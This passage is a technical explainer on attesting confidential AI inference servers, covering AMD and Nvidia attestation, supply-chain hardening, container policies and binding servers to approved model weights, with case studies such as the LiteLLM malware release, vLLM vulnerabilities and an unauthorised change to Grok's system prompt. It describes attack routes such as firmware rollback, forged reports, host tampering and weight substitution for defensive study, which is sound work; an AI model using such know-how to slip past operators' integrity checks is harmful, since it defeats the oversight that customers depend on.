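and the firmware at version $v$ receives the seed $s_v$, from which it derives its signing key. Version 8 receives the root seed hashed 247 times, and version 7 receives it hashed 248 times. Version 8 can get from its own seed to version 7's by hashing once more. Version 7 would have to run the hash function backwards to get version 8's seed, which nobody knows how to do.

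Permanent code in the chip computes the hashes before any updatable firmware runs. It then locks the root seed and erases the seeds of versions newer than the installed one. Shen and Qin describe three such chains in sequence on Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP, with one each for the Secure Processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode (its lowest-level updatable instructions).

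Suppose version 7 has a security flaw that version 8 fixes. An attacker reinstalls version 7, takes control of it and writes "version 8" in a report. The verifier fetches the chip's certificate for version 8 from AMD. The certificate contains the public key for $s_8$, but the attacker can only sign with a key from $s_7$ or older, so the signature check fails.

The attacker could also report version 7 truthfully. The report's signature would pass, because AMD's service issues certificates for old versions too. The hash chain makes the version number trustworthy, but it protects a hospital only if the hospital sets a minimum version and the verifier rejects anything older.

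The one-way rule lets new firmware sign as old firmware, and AMD's firmware specification allows the chip to compute the key for any version up to the current one. A cloud company can therefore install an update and keep signing with the previous version's key until its customers have fetched the new certificates. It can also install an update provisionally and go back if something breaks. Until it commits to the update, the chip signs with the key for the last committed version or an earlier one. Either way, the report may understate how new the firmware is, so a strict verifier might refuse a safe machine, but it won't accept an outdated one.

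Attestation depends on the root seed staying secret. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from Milan processors using only software, which lets an attacker forge reports for any firmware version on those chips.

A VCEK also identifies the physical chip, which some cloud companies would rather not reveal. They can instead use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, which AMD derives from a seed that it keeps for each enrolled company. Its certificate leaves out the chip's identity, so the hospital would know that the report came from AMD hardware enrolled by its cloud company, but not from which machine.

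### Adding the GPU to the check

AMD's report covers the processor and the CVM but not the GPU. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine made of several separately attested parts a composite device. A lead part collects evidence from the others and passes it to the verifier. In a confidential GPU server, software in the CVM does this.

Gu and colleagues traced the GPU's side of attestation on an H100. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. As the GPU starts, it derives a separate attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses that key to sign its reports. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and three more certificates link the identity key to Nvidia's root.

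The verifier gets two of the five certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier replaces the root with its own copy. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, and then requests the report.

Nvidia's report has 64 separate records, each with the digest of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, whereas AMD combines everything into one launch measurement. The reference values come from signed files that Nvidia calls reference integrity manifests. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads the matching manifests, checks their signatures and compares the records with the reference values one by one. If they all match, the CVM's user can switch the GPU to its ready state. A match shows that the GPU is running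 firmware that Nvidia released. Because that firmware is closed source, outsiders can't rebuild it to find out what the approved digests stand for.

In the setup that Gu and colleagues describe, the GPU's verifier runs inside the CVM. The hospital can rely on the verifier's result only if the CVM's own measurement covers the verifier program, because otherwise the provider could install one that approves everything.

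Nvidia also runs a verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. In a developer post, Nvidia says the service checks the GPU's report together with the AMD or Intel measurements, and that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and doesn't slow down individual requests after that. This suits a provider that wants to check a server before giving it secrets, such as the key to encrypted weights, but a hospital that connects months later would want its own check.

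Two valid reports don't prove that the processor and the GPU are in the same server, because an operator could submit a report from a GPU in another machine. The composite check also has to establish that they are.

### Who does the checking

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the roles. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result, much as an employer contacts a job applicant's former employers. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can show to many relying parties until the result expires.

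Cohere, which develops and sells language models, uses both. Its Model Vault Encrypted service runs models in CVMs with confidential GPUs, on either AMD or Intel processors. The customer runs the Cohere OHTTP proxy, a program that checks the server before sending it any prompts. Cohere's product documentation page *Remote Attestation* describes the two procedures.

On AMD machines, the proxy sends a nonce and receives the raw evidence. It checks the processor's evidence itself, which makes it both verifier and relying party. It sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, checks Nvidia's signature on the verdict and applies its own policy to the verdict. Cohere uses the service only for the GPU, although Nvidia says it also covers the processor.

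On Intel machines, the server sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service. If the evidence matches the policy registered there, Intel issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The server presents the token to the proxy, which checks Intel's signature and confirms that the measurements match the approved policy. If the evidence doesn't match, Intel issues no token and the proxy refuses the connection.

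The passport arrangement makes the client's job simpler, because the proxy has to handle only one token format and trust one signer. However, the customer relies on Intel's service as well as its chip, and a long outage at the service would leave the server without a valid token. The verdict may also be a few minutes old. Intel lets a customer submit a token and receive proof that the services behind it were running unmodified code inside SGX, Intel's older TEE for individual programs. This reduces the trust a customer must place in the service's staff, but the proof still depends on hardware made by Intel.

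Both arrangements must also guard against a host that forwards a genuine CVM's evidence and then takes the customer's connection itself. Cohere's CVM therefore generates an encryption key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and ties the public key to the evidence through the report's data field. The proxy encrypts each prompt with that public key, so a host that forwards the evidence still can't read the prompt.

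Cohere publishes the reference values as signed policies. It also supplies the server's software and the proxy that checks it. Cohere says that the server's code is open and that anyone can rebuild it and recompute the measurements. If nobody independent has done so, a successful check shows a hospital only that the server started the software Cohere released. The check would reveal that an administrator at the cloud company had replaced the software, but not that Cohere had made a mistake or a hidden change.

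### What a valid report establishes

When an AMD server passes every check, the verifier can conclude only that a key AMD certified for a particular chip and firmware version signed the report. According to that report, a CVM with debugging off started from software with a particular digest, and something inside the CVM supplied the 64 bytes of data after the verifier chose its nonce. If the cloud company's key signed the report instead of the chip's, the verifier can tell that the report came from an enrolled machine, but not which one. Both cases assume that nobody has stolen the key.

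The attestation report doesn't show that the software is secure. The measurement stays the same when someone discovers a security hole in the inference engine, and an approved image that contains a back door will still match its reference value.

The report also does not show whether the software has been altered since it started. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than its signature. AMD's Secure Processor finishes the launch measurement before the CVM begins to run, so a server that started in March will put the same measurement in a report in June, even if an attacker took over the inference engine in April.

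The claim in Cohere's documentation that its repeated checks reflect the server's current state is true of the firmware version and any measurements that the software adds while running, but not of the launch measurement. Checking more often doesn't fix this, because an attacker who controls the software in the CVM can request new reports too. Asad and colleagues point out that such an attacker could put their own key in the report's data field. The hospital would then verify a genuine report, with a fresh nonce and the right measurement, and encrypt its patient records with the attacker's key.

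## How a serving image is hardened and kept unchanged

A valid attestation report shows that the hospital's server started the approved software, but not that the software was safe to approve. A serving image contains too much code for a hospital to review, and most of it comes from outside the provider. The image's makers therefore record where the code came from and how they built the image. Once the image is running, other measures stop the operator from adding a container, swapping a file or opening a command shell inside the CVM.

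### From source code to a fixed digest

Suppose the hospital's provider builds its image around vLLM, which depends on many other packages. If the build installs the newest version of each package, two builds a week apart can contain different code. The provider therefore pins its dependencies by listing the exact version and digest of every package, and the build stops if a download doesn't match.

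Two builds from the same pinned packages can still differ, because compilers and packaging tools write details such as the date or the build folder's name into their output. A reproducible build sets these details to fixed values or removes them, so the same source always produces the same image, bit for bit. An outsider can then rebuild the image and compare digests, as Cohere invites its customers to do. This is the best evidence that an image matches its source, because it doesn't depend on the builder's honesty.

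The provider also keeps a list of every package in each image, usually called a software bill of materials (SBOM). When someone discovers a flaw in a package, the provider can search these lists for the images that contain that package.

A provenance record describes the source code the image was built from, the build process and the party that ran it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification whose *Build* page defines four levels of how far a customer can rely on such a record.

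| Level | What the customer gets | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No record | Nothing |
| L1 | A record, possibly unsigned and easy to forge | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| L2 | A record that a hosted build service generates and signs | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The same, from a service that keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

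Finally, the provider signs the image's digest and uploads the image to a registry, a server that distributes container images. The operator can request the image by its digest or by a tag, a readable name such as `latest`. The owner of the image can usually move a tag to a different image, but a digest always refers to the same one.

Trustee, an open-source verifier for confidential containers, checks the digests of other software, but the installation file for version 0.21.0 doesn't check Trustee's own. Nvidia's *Attestation* guide warns that the file requests Trustee's three main components by the tag `latest`, so users get whatever the tag points to on the day they install it. Nvidia lists the three digests to use instead.

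### Malware in a signed release

In October 2026, an attacker put malware into a signed release of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that forwards requests to many providers' models. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker apparently had stolen login tokens for three of the company's engineers. The attacker used one account to change the release process and start a release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the records. For about two and a half hours on 21 October, four tags, including `latest`, pointed to an image that stole passwords and keys and loaded tools for running more code.

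LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after an earlier attack in March. *LiteLLM*, a report in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, describes signed images, tags that nobody could reassign and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. But in the week of the later attack, the company had temporarily widened its release rights so two engineers could ship daily fixes. The attacker's version of the release process fetched its source from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm, then signed the result as usual.

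Customers who checked only the signature would have accepted the image, because LiteLLM's own process had signed it. The build record named the false repository, so an automatic comparison with the expected name would have caught the extra hyphen. A high SLSA level wouldn't have helped without that comparison, because the levels concern whether the record is accurate, and this one was accurate. The official source for the version was clean, so an independent rebuild would also have revealed a mismatch. Operators who had pinned an earlier version's digest would have stayed on that version. Attestation would not have caught the malware if the provider had approved the new digest.

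### Why an ordinary container is open to its host

The host can access an ordinary container's memory and files, and it also downloads and unpacks the container image. If the provider specifies a digest, software on the host checks the download against it, but a dishonest operator can replace that software with a version that accepts any image.

Containers can also fail to protect the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw let a malicious container take full control of the host. Nvidia's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering among the possible effects. On a machine shared by several customers, an attacker could have rented one container and altered the model in another. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine would probably have limited the damage, because the attacker would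 have escaped only into their own.

Kata Containers, an open-source project, provides this separation by starting a small virtual machine for each pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together. But Kata normally downloads the container images on the host and passes the files into the virtual machine, so a dishonest host operator can still change them on the way.

A related project, Confidential Containers, makes the virtual machine a CVM and moves the download inside it. Its *Design Overview* explains why each CVM encloses a pod. A CVM around a whole Kubernetes server would include the cluster's management software, which the customer would then have to trust. A CVM around each container would force containers that work together to send their traffic through the untrusted host. Inside one pod, the hospital's inference engine and a small program that handles encryption can exchange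 data without it leaving protected memory.

The host still controls when the pod starts, and it sends requests to the Kata agent, a program inside the CVM, to create each container. The host can therefore also send harmful requests.

### A small guest that can't change on disk

The guest operating system only needs to start the GPU, obtain the containers and run them. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a guest with a cut-down file system and a purpose-built start-up program in place of a general Linux distribution. Leaving out shells, remote login and package managers gives administrators fewer ways to get in, intruders fewer tools and the provider less software to patch.

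The guest's files also need protection, because the launch measurement normally leaves out file systems on disk. One solution is to put all the files in the initial RAM disk, which the hardware measures. Nvidia's *Early Access* guide to its confidential containers uses this arrangement. Keeping all the files in the RAM disk suits a small guest, because they have to fit in memory.

For larger file systems, Linux has a feature called dm-verity, which checks each block of data as the system reads it. The builder prepares the file system as follows.

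1. Divide it into 4 KB blocks and compute a 32-byte digest of each one.
2. Pack the digests into new 4 KB blocks, 128 to a block.
3. Compute the digests of those blocks and pack them in the same way, until only one block remains.
4. Compute the digest of that last block, called the root hash.

An 8 GiB file system has 2,097,152 data blocks. Their digests fill 16,384 blocks, the digests of those fill 128, and the digests of those fill one. To check a data block, the kernel computes its digest and compares it with the stored one, then checks the block that holds the stored digest, and so on up to the root hash. This takes at most four digest computations, and fewer when the kernel has already checked the upper blocks. If the host changes one bit on the disk, the next read of that block from disk fails.

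The builder can put the root hash on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers. This 32-byte hash then links all 8 GiB to the attestation report, even though the server reads most of the data after launch. Container images can have the same protection. *Kata Containers*, a set of technical notes, describes presenting each image layer as a read-only disk whose root hash the agent checks before use.

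dm-verity protects data on disk but not the copy in memory. An intruder who takes control of the inference engine can change its behaviour without touching a single file.

### Containers that arrive after the measurement

Confidential Containers uses the same guest image for every customer, which makes the guest easier to inspect. It also means the launch measurement is the same whether the CVM later runs the hospital's inference engine or a program that answers at random, because the container arrives after that measurement is taken.

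The project closes this gap with a policy, a file that lists what the host may ask the agent to do. The example policy on Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* page allows one container image, identified by digest, and blocks every request to run a command inside it except `whoami`, which prints the current user's name. An administrator therefore can't use `kubectl exec` to get into the CVM.

The host supplies the policy, so the CVM has to check it. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* describes how Contrast, a product based on Kata, does this.

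1. The host starts the CVM and passes it the policy file. It also gives the processor a digest of the file, which the processor places in a separate field of the attestation report.
2. Before the agent starts, a small program in the guest computes the file's digest and compares it with that field. If they differ, the program stops the launch.
3. The agent loads the policy and refuses any container, environment variable, mounted folder or host request that the policy doesn't allow.
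4. A verifier compares both the launch measurement and the policy digest with its reference values.

If a host substitutes a looser policy, the guest will therefore stop if the host reports the original policy's digest, and the verifier will refuse the server if the host reports the new one's. The signed report covers the policy, which identifies the containers by digest, so the verifier can determine which containers the server can run before any of them arrives.

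The protection depends on what the policy allows. Red Hat, which sells a version of this technology, warns customers in its configuration guide not to use the default policy in production because it is permissive. They must at least disable the request that opens a command session. A hospital that checked the launch measurement but not the policy might not notice that the operator could open a shell.

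Writing a strict policy is difficult because Kubernetes is designed to change things while a pod runs. *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, a conference talk by Kulke, a developer on the project, describes pods as highly dynamic and subject to factors that are hard to predict. For instance, Kubernetes adds its own environment variables, so the policy has to allow some that its author couldn't list in advance.

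Edgeless Systems acknowledges that the host can still start Contrast's containers in any order, leave some out, or omit environment variables that the policy expects. Contrast also doesn't check the integrity of mounted folders other than a container's main file system. Kubernetes often delivers settings in such folders, so if the hospital's engine read its temperature setting or hidden system prompt from one, the host could change it without changing the attestation report. The provider can avoid this by putting the settings inside the container image.

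### SEED: measuring each container as it runs

A policy fixed at launch restricts what can happen later but keeps no record of it. *SEED* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*) proposes a system that keeps measuring after launch.

Their CVM starts with little more than a single file of about 22 MB, which combines a reduced Linux kernel with the program that runs containers. They compare this with 690 MB for a typical confidential virtual machine. They shortened the container program's main library by 45%, largely by removing features that isolate customers from one another, since each CVM has only one customer. The CVM also contains a virtual TPM, a software version of the PC security chip that stores measurements. It runs at a higher privilege level than the kernel, so the kernel can't rewrite the measurements.

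The customer's attestation service checks this small system and then sends it the encrypted container image. Each container gets its own measurement register. Before a file runs, the kernel computes the file's digest and adds it to the container's register, using the same chaining as the hardware at launch. About once a second, the virtual TPM signs the registers that have changed and sends them to the attestation service with a list of the new digests. The service can repeat the calculation to see which files ran and in what order.

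The kernel blocks unknown files only if the customer supplies a list of approved digests. Without the list, a malicious file runs and the service detects it up to a second later. An inference service would need the list because a malicious program can change an answer in that second, even if, as Jarkas and colleagues argue, no code can run without being measured.

Python programs may be a weak point, and vLLM is written largely in Python. The kernel checks named in the paper run when a program starts or loads a file as machine code. A Python interpreter reads its scripts as ordinary data, so a script downloaded later might not trigger the checks.

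The researchers say they evaluated SEED against 11 attack vectors from an earlier survey, but their results table lists ten attacks that refer to only nine of those vectors. They judge that SEED blocks eight of the ten, including swapping image layers after attestation, adding a malicious container and restoring an old signed layer, and that it only confines the other two, which involve abuse of Kubernetes settings and attacks on the kernel inside the CVM. They rate a competing system, Gramine-TDX, as open to four of the ten. These ratings come from analysing the designs, and the paper reports no experiments that carried out the attacks.

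The speed results vary widely. SEED's throughput is within 5% of normal, according to the abstract. Its container program was the fastest of five with the NGINX web server but reached only 45 to 51% of the best result with Apache, which uses many processes. In UnixBench, a set of operating-system tests, the small system ran one arithmetic test 173 times as fast as Ubuntu. A smaller kernel can't plausibly make arithmetic that much faster, so the two systems probably didn't do the same work. The tests of system calls, file copying and starting new processes failed.

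All the tests used a virtual machine with four processor cores and no GPU, and the largest language model tested was BERT, which is tiny by current standards. The hospital's server would also need Nvidia's driver inside the CVM, which would add to the 22 MB. SEED shows that a CVM can accept containers late and still account for them, but hasn't yet shown this for a server running a large model.

### Approved software with security holes

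Jarkas and colleagues state that SEED doesn't protect against flaws in the application or its supply chain. Nvidia's design, according to its *Trust & Threat Model*, doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code or a malicious image from the model provider. vLLM had several serious flaws in 2026, and an attested server running it would have had the same flaws as any other server.

One of them let an outsider run code on the server by sending it specially made media. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1 as affected. The security company Orca Security reported a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and no confirmed attacks as of the flaw's disclosure in February. Inside a CVM, an intruder who used this flaw could have altered the hospital's summaries while the server continued to produce valid attestation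 reports.

According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* page, the attack depended on a separate flaw in a JPEG 2000 decoder. Few operators would think of a picture decoder as part of their language model, so a component list would have helped them find it. Removing unneeded components would have helped more. The hospital sends only text, so it could have used a serving image without picture and video decoders, which wouldn't have had this weakness.

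Some models come with Python code as well as weights, and vLLM has a setting that controls whether to run it. In *CVE-2026-22807*, Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, explains that versions from 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0 could run this code at start-up without checking the setting. Anyone who could change the model's folder could therefore run their own program inside the server, and the image's measurement would still match its reference value.

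The first fix was incomplete. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* page reports that version 0.14.1 still ignored the setting for two model families because their code kept it permanently switched on. A related flaw lasted until version 0.22.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a security check that Python skips in optimised mode, which a single environment variable can turn on.

A digest for the whole model folder, including any code in it, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting these flaws by altering an approved model. Blocking downloads from inside the CVM would also have helped prevent this. A policy that fixes the environment variables would have stopped the host from switching on the optimised mode. All three steps leave the faulty code in place but make it harder to reach.

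### Patching without approving a bad build

An operator who wanted the fixes in vLLM 0.14.0, 0.14.1 and 0.22.0 had to replace the serving image three times. Each replacement has a new digest, so it fails the check against the old reference value, just as a malicious change would.

Confidential Containers reduces the work of an update by separating the guest from the containers. A new version of vLLM changes the container's digest, and therefore the policy and the policy's digest, but not the launch measurement. A patch to the guest kernel changes the launch measurement for every customer who uses that guest.

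During an update, the verifier has to accept both the old and new images. The provider adds the new reference value, replaces the servers one by one and then removes the old value. If it removes the old value too early, the hospital's client will refuse servers still running the old image. If it never removes the old value, an operator can keep running the vulnerable image and pass every check, so a reference value needs an expiry date as well as an approval.

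Delaying updates can leave servers open to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that took over servers to mine cryptocurrency. On LiteLLM servers, the attackers probably used a flaw fixed in April 2026. They began scanning widely in May, so operators had only weeks to install the update.

Updating LiteLLM immediately would have been just as harmful on 21 October, because it installed the malicious release, which operators avoided if they waited until the next day. The two problems may be connected, because Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM suspects the attacker got into its internal server through a recently patched vulnerability.

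Requiring a second person to approve each new reference value protects against a stolen account only if a single break-in can't expose both people's credentials. LiteLLM's release also needed a second person's approval, but the company believes the attacker found the engineers' tokens in the logs of a single internal server.

In Nvidia's model, a key-release authority separate from the machines' operator controls the reference values. That authority could require an independent rebuild before it approves anything. The rebuild can start automatically as soon as a release appears, so an urgent repair wouldn't have to wait for days. If LiteLLM's builds had been reproducible, a rebuild from the official source would have exposed version 1.107.0 before any server ran it. A rebuild can't detect malicious code that is already in the official source, so someone still has to review what changed. Part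 of that review is harder for Confidential Containers itself. CNCF's *Confidential Containers Self-assessment*, which the project hasn't completed, states that the project doesn't generate a component list for its own software.

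## How the attested server is tied to the intended model

Even a reviewed serving image can load the wrong weights, because the inference engine normally reads them after the launch measurement. Building the weights into the measured image would solve this, but every model would then need its own image. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside TEEs, wanted to use one image for many models, so it needed attestation to cover data that the server reads after launch.

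### A digest in the measured configuration

Tinfoil's tool, Modelwrap, treats the weights like a read-only system disk. The blog post and Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describe the procedure.

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and checks the files against the site's checksums.
2. It packs them into a read-only file system and computes a dm-verity root hash for it.
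3. Tinfoil writes the root hash into a configuration file, which also names the container images and the CVM version. It puts the digest of this file on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers.
4. At start-up, a program in the CVM checks the configuration file against that digest. The kernel then checks each block of weights as the engine reads it.

The attestation report therefore commits the server to particular weights before the server reads any of them. dm-verity's digests take up about 0.8% extra space, or 1.1 GB for the hospital's model. In Tinfoil's tests on a fast disk, reading the files for the first time took about 80% longer with the checks on. dm-verity plays no part once the weights are in GPU memory, so it slows only the loading and can't detect memory faults that occur afterward.

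A server can also hash its own weights at start-up. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a server that does this once and includes the digest in its signed statements. *KNOX* (2026) does the same for every model in a chain, so that nobody can replace one undetected. Modelwrap stops the server from loading the wrong weights, whereas a start-up digest only identifies the loaded weights, and the verifier must reject them if they are wrong.

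The hospital's model is open-weight, so the hospital can run Modelwrap on the same published version and compare the root hashes. A customer of a secret model can't do that. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that such a customer learns only that something with a given digest is running, and has to trust whoever supplied the reference value. The digest would still show that the weights hadn't changed since the customer last tested the service.

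### A signature from the developer

A developer can publish the correct digests in a signed file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A model is usually a folder of files that includes the weights, settings and tokenizer (the table that turns text into token numbers). In OMS, a manifest lists every file with its digest, and the developer signs the whole manifest. If someone combines the real weights with a different tokenizer, the model will no longer match the signed manifest.

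The signer can use a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a bare key, or a login identity confirmed by Sigstore, a public signing service. If the certificate is self-signed, the hospital needs another way to find out whose key it is.

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One example is Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers check the signature with Nvidia's certificate, so a valid signature shows that Nvidia published that copy, but not that Meta approved it.

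Like a container signature, a model signature doesn't show what a server loaded. A provider could download the signed 16-bit model, verify it and serve the 8-bit version. If the developer had signed both versions, the 8-bit files would also pass verification, unless the check required a particular version. Software inside the CVM could verify the signature at start-up, but Tinfoil objects that a malicious hypervisor could change the disk after the check but before the model loads.

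A signature and a measured digest work well together. Whoever prepares the reference value can verify the developer's signature on the model files once and then put the digest of those files in the measured configuration.

### Weights that only an approved server can decrypt

Some customers want to run a model in their own data centres even though its developer keeps the weights secret. Nvidia has published a reference architecture (a design for others to copy) for this situation. The developer delivers the weights encrypted, and the server gets the key only after attestation. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps.

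1. The developer builds and signs the guest image, encrypts the weights, and stores the key in a key management system along with rules for releasing it.
2. The operator sets up the firmware, the host's software and the GPU's confidential mode.
3. The operator launches a CVM from the developer's image.
4. The CVM goes through attestation, with evidence from the processor, the GPU and the guest.
5. A key broker, the service that hands out keys, checks the requester's identity and the verifier's result.
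6. The broker sends the key into the CVM over a secure channel.
7. The engine reads the weights inside protected memory.
8. The server starts accepting requests.

If anyone changes the engine, a driver or a relevant setting, the server gets no production key until someone approves the new measurement, according to Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*.

The broker can only tell workloads apart if their evidence differs. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes servers that run a whole Kubernetes machine inside one CVM. Two pods on such a machine have the same attestation even if they run different containers, so if the broker checked only the launch measurement, one pod could fetch the other's key. The company therefore also ties the key to the digest of the container image and its start-up arguments.

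### Proof for the owner or for the user

Nvidia's architecture mainly protects the model's owner. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* has a table that lists a "confidentiality role" for each layer but no integrity roles. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the architecture claims that the developer and the customer can both verify that inference runs in the approved environment without tampering. But a customer who verifies the environment still doesn't know which weights are in it. The developer controls the image, the encrypted file and the key, so it could encrypt an 8-bit version of the model with the same key without changing the measurements the customer sees.

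The arrangement offers more protection against a dishonest operator, who doesn't have the key and so can't encrypt a substitute file. This works only if the image rejects unencrypted weights and the encryption authenticates the data, which ordinary disk encryption doesn't do.

The table compares the three techniques when an operator without the key tries to serve something other than the 16-bit weights.

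| What the operator tries | Digest in the measured configuration | Signature checked at start-up | Encrypted weights with a released key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own 8-bit copy | The read fails | The check fails | The copy loads only if the image accepts unencrypted weights |
| An 8-bit version that the developer also issued | The read fails | The check passes unless it names the version | The version loads if the same key opens it |
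| A change to the disk after the start-up check | The read fails | The change goes unnoticed | The server notices only if the encryption authenticates the data |

Nvidia's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the weights' digest and signature among the requirements for fetching the weights, but it says the software inside the CVM uses them, not the customer. To give the customer proof as well, the developer could put the digest in the measured configuration and publish it. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the developer must use attestation to check the server before releasing the key, and the user must use it to check that the server will run the approved model and code.

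For the hospital's open-weight model, a digest in the measured configuration is enough.

### What "the intended model" includes

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) notes that attestation can tie a connection to a particular execution environment, but the application still has to define which models it approves. A useful definition of the intended model covers everything that affects the probabilities of its answers, except what the customer chooses in each request. For the hospital, that includes at least seven things besides the weights file.

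| Component | What the hospital should specify | What could go wrong with the right weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16-bit weights, with no conversion after loading | The engine rounds the weights to 8 bits as it loads them |
| Tokenizer | The developer's files, by digest | A different file splits drug names and doses incorrectly |
| Adapters | None | Extra weights push the summaries towards one manufacturer's drug |
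| System prompt | The exact text | A hidden instruction leaves out side effects |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit and any penalties | A low length limit cuts off the list of allergies |
| Safety filters | Which filter and version, or none | A filter deletes a passage about an overdose |
| Routing | Only servers with this configuration | A gateway sends one request in ten to another model |

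The provider can put the first six in the measured image or in a configuration file whose digest the attestation report covers. If the hospital's software sends the temperature with each request, the configuration should make the server use that value.

The number format needs its own entry because many engines can quantize a 16-bit file while loading it. The file's digest would still match even if the server were running an 8-bit model. A customer who agrees to quantized weights still needs a way to verify which original they came from. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a TEE that receives the full model, quantizes it, and signs a statement with the digests of both versions. A hospital that accepted 8-bit weights could use such a statement to trace them to the developer's release.

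An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original file. *AttestLLM* (2025), which deals with models on users' devices, lists adding an adapter as one way to get around a check of the weights. The configuration therefore has to exclude adapters or include their digests. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* computes one digest over both the base model and its adapter.

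Routing is harder to verify because the router is a separate program. Tinfoil runs the router in a separate CVM. The router program contains the list of which code repository supplies each model, so Tinfoil can't change the list without changing the router's measurement. The router checks a model server's attestation report before forwarding any request to it.

This design still has a gap. The list names a repository, and the router accepts the measurement from that repository's latest release. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights under the same model name without changing the router's measurement. The new release would appear in a public log, so Tinfoil couldn't hide it, but the hospital would have to check the release as well as the router to detect the change.

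### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that someone changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed xAI's code review. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

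A digest of the weights would not have caught this change, which affected only the prompt. Attestation of the whole server would also have missed it if the server fetched its prompt after launch. If the prompt had been in the measured configuration, a server with the new text would have failed the check against the old reference value. That check only helps if someone performs it. People reading replies on X don't, but X's own software could have checked the server and refused to use it.

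That would have helped only if the person who made the change couldn't also approve a new reference value. If the same code review had controlled both, bypassing it would have been enough to make the altered server pass. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions an earlier unapproved prompt change in February 2025, which an xAI co-founder blamed on an employee, so the company had reason to have different people approve reference values and prompt changes.

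Publishing the prompts was not enough either. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. According to NDTV's *We deeply apologise*, xAI traced the fault to an upstream code update that was live for 16 hours and exposed Grok to extremist user posts. xAI also blamed a line in the instructions. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which xAI updated by hand.

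If attestation had covered the July prompt, anyone able to check the report could have seen that the prompt's digest didn't match the published text. But attestation wouldn't necessarily have stopped the update, because xAI could have approved the new code before discovering the fault. No launch measurement could cover the users' posts, because they arrived while the bot was running.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

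Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults, none caused by malice, that made some Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. After one request was misrouted, follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

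Attestation could have caught this bug if the verifier had a separate reference value for the standard Sonnet 4 configuration and the measurement covered the context setting. A verifier with a single list of approved measurements would have accepted the wrong servers, because they were genuine Anthropic servers. The hospital's table lists this fault under routing.

The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic installed on 25 August on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. Attestation would probably not have caught the bug, because Anthropic installed the setting deliberately, without knowing it was faulty, and would have approved the new measurement at the same time. Attestation could have caught the setting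 if it had reached the servers without approval.

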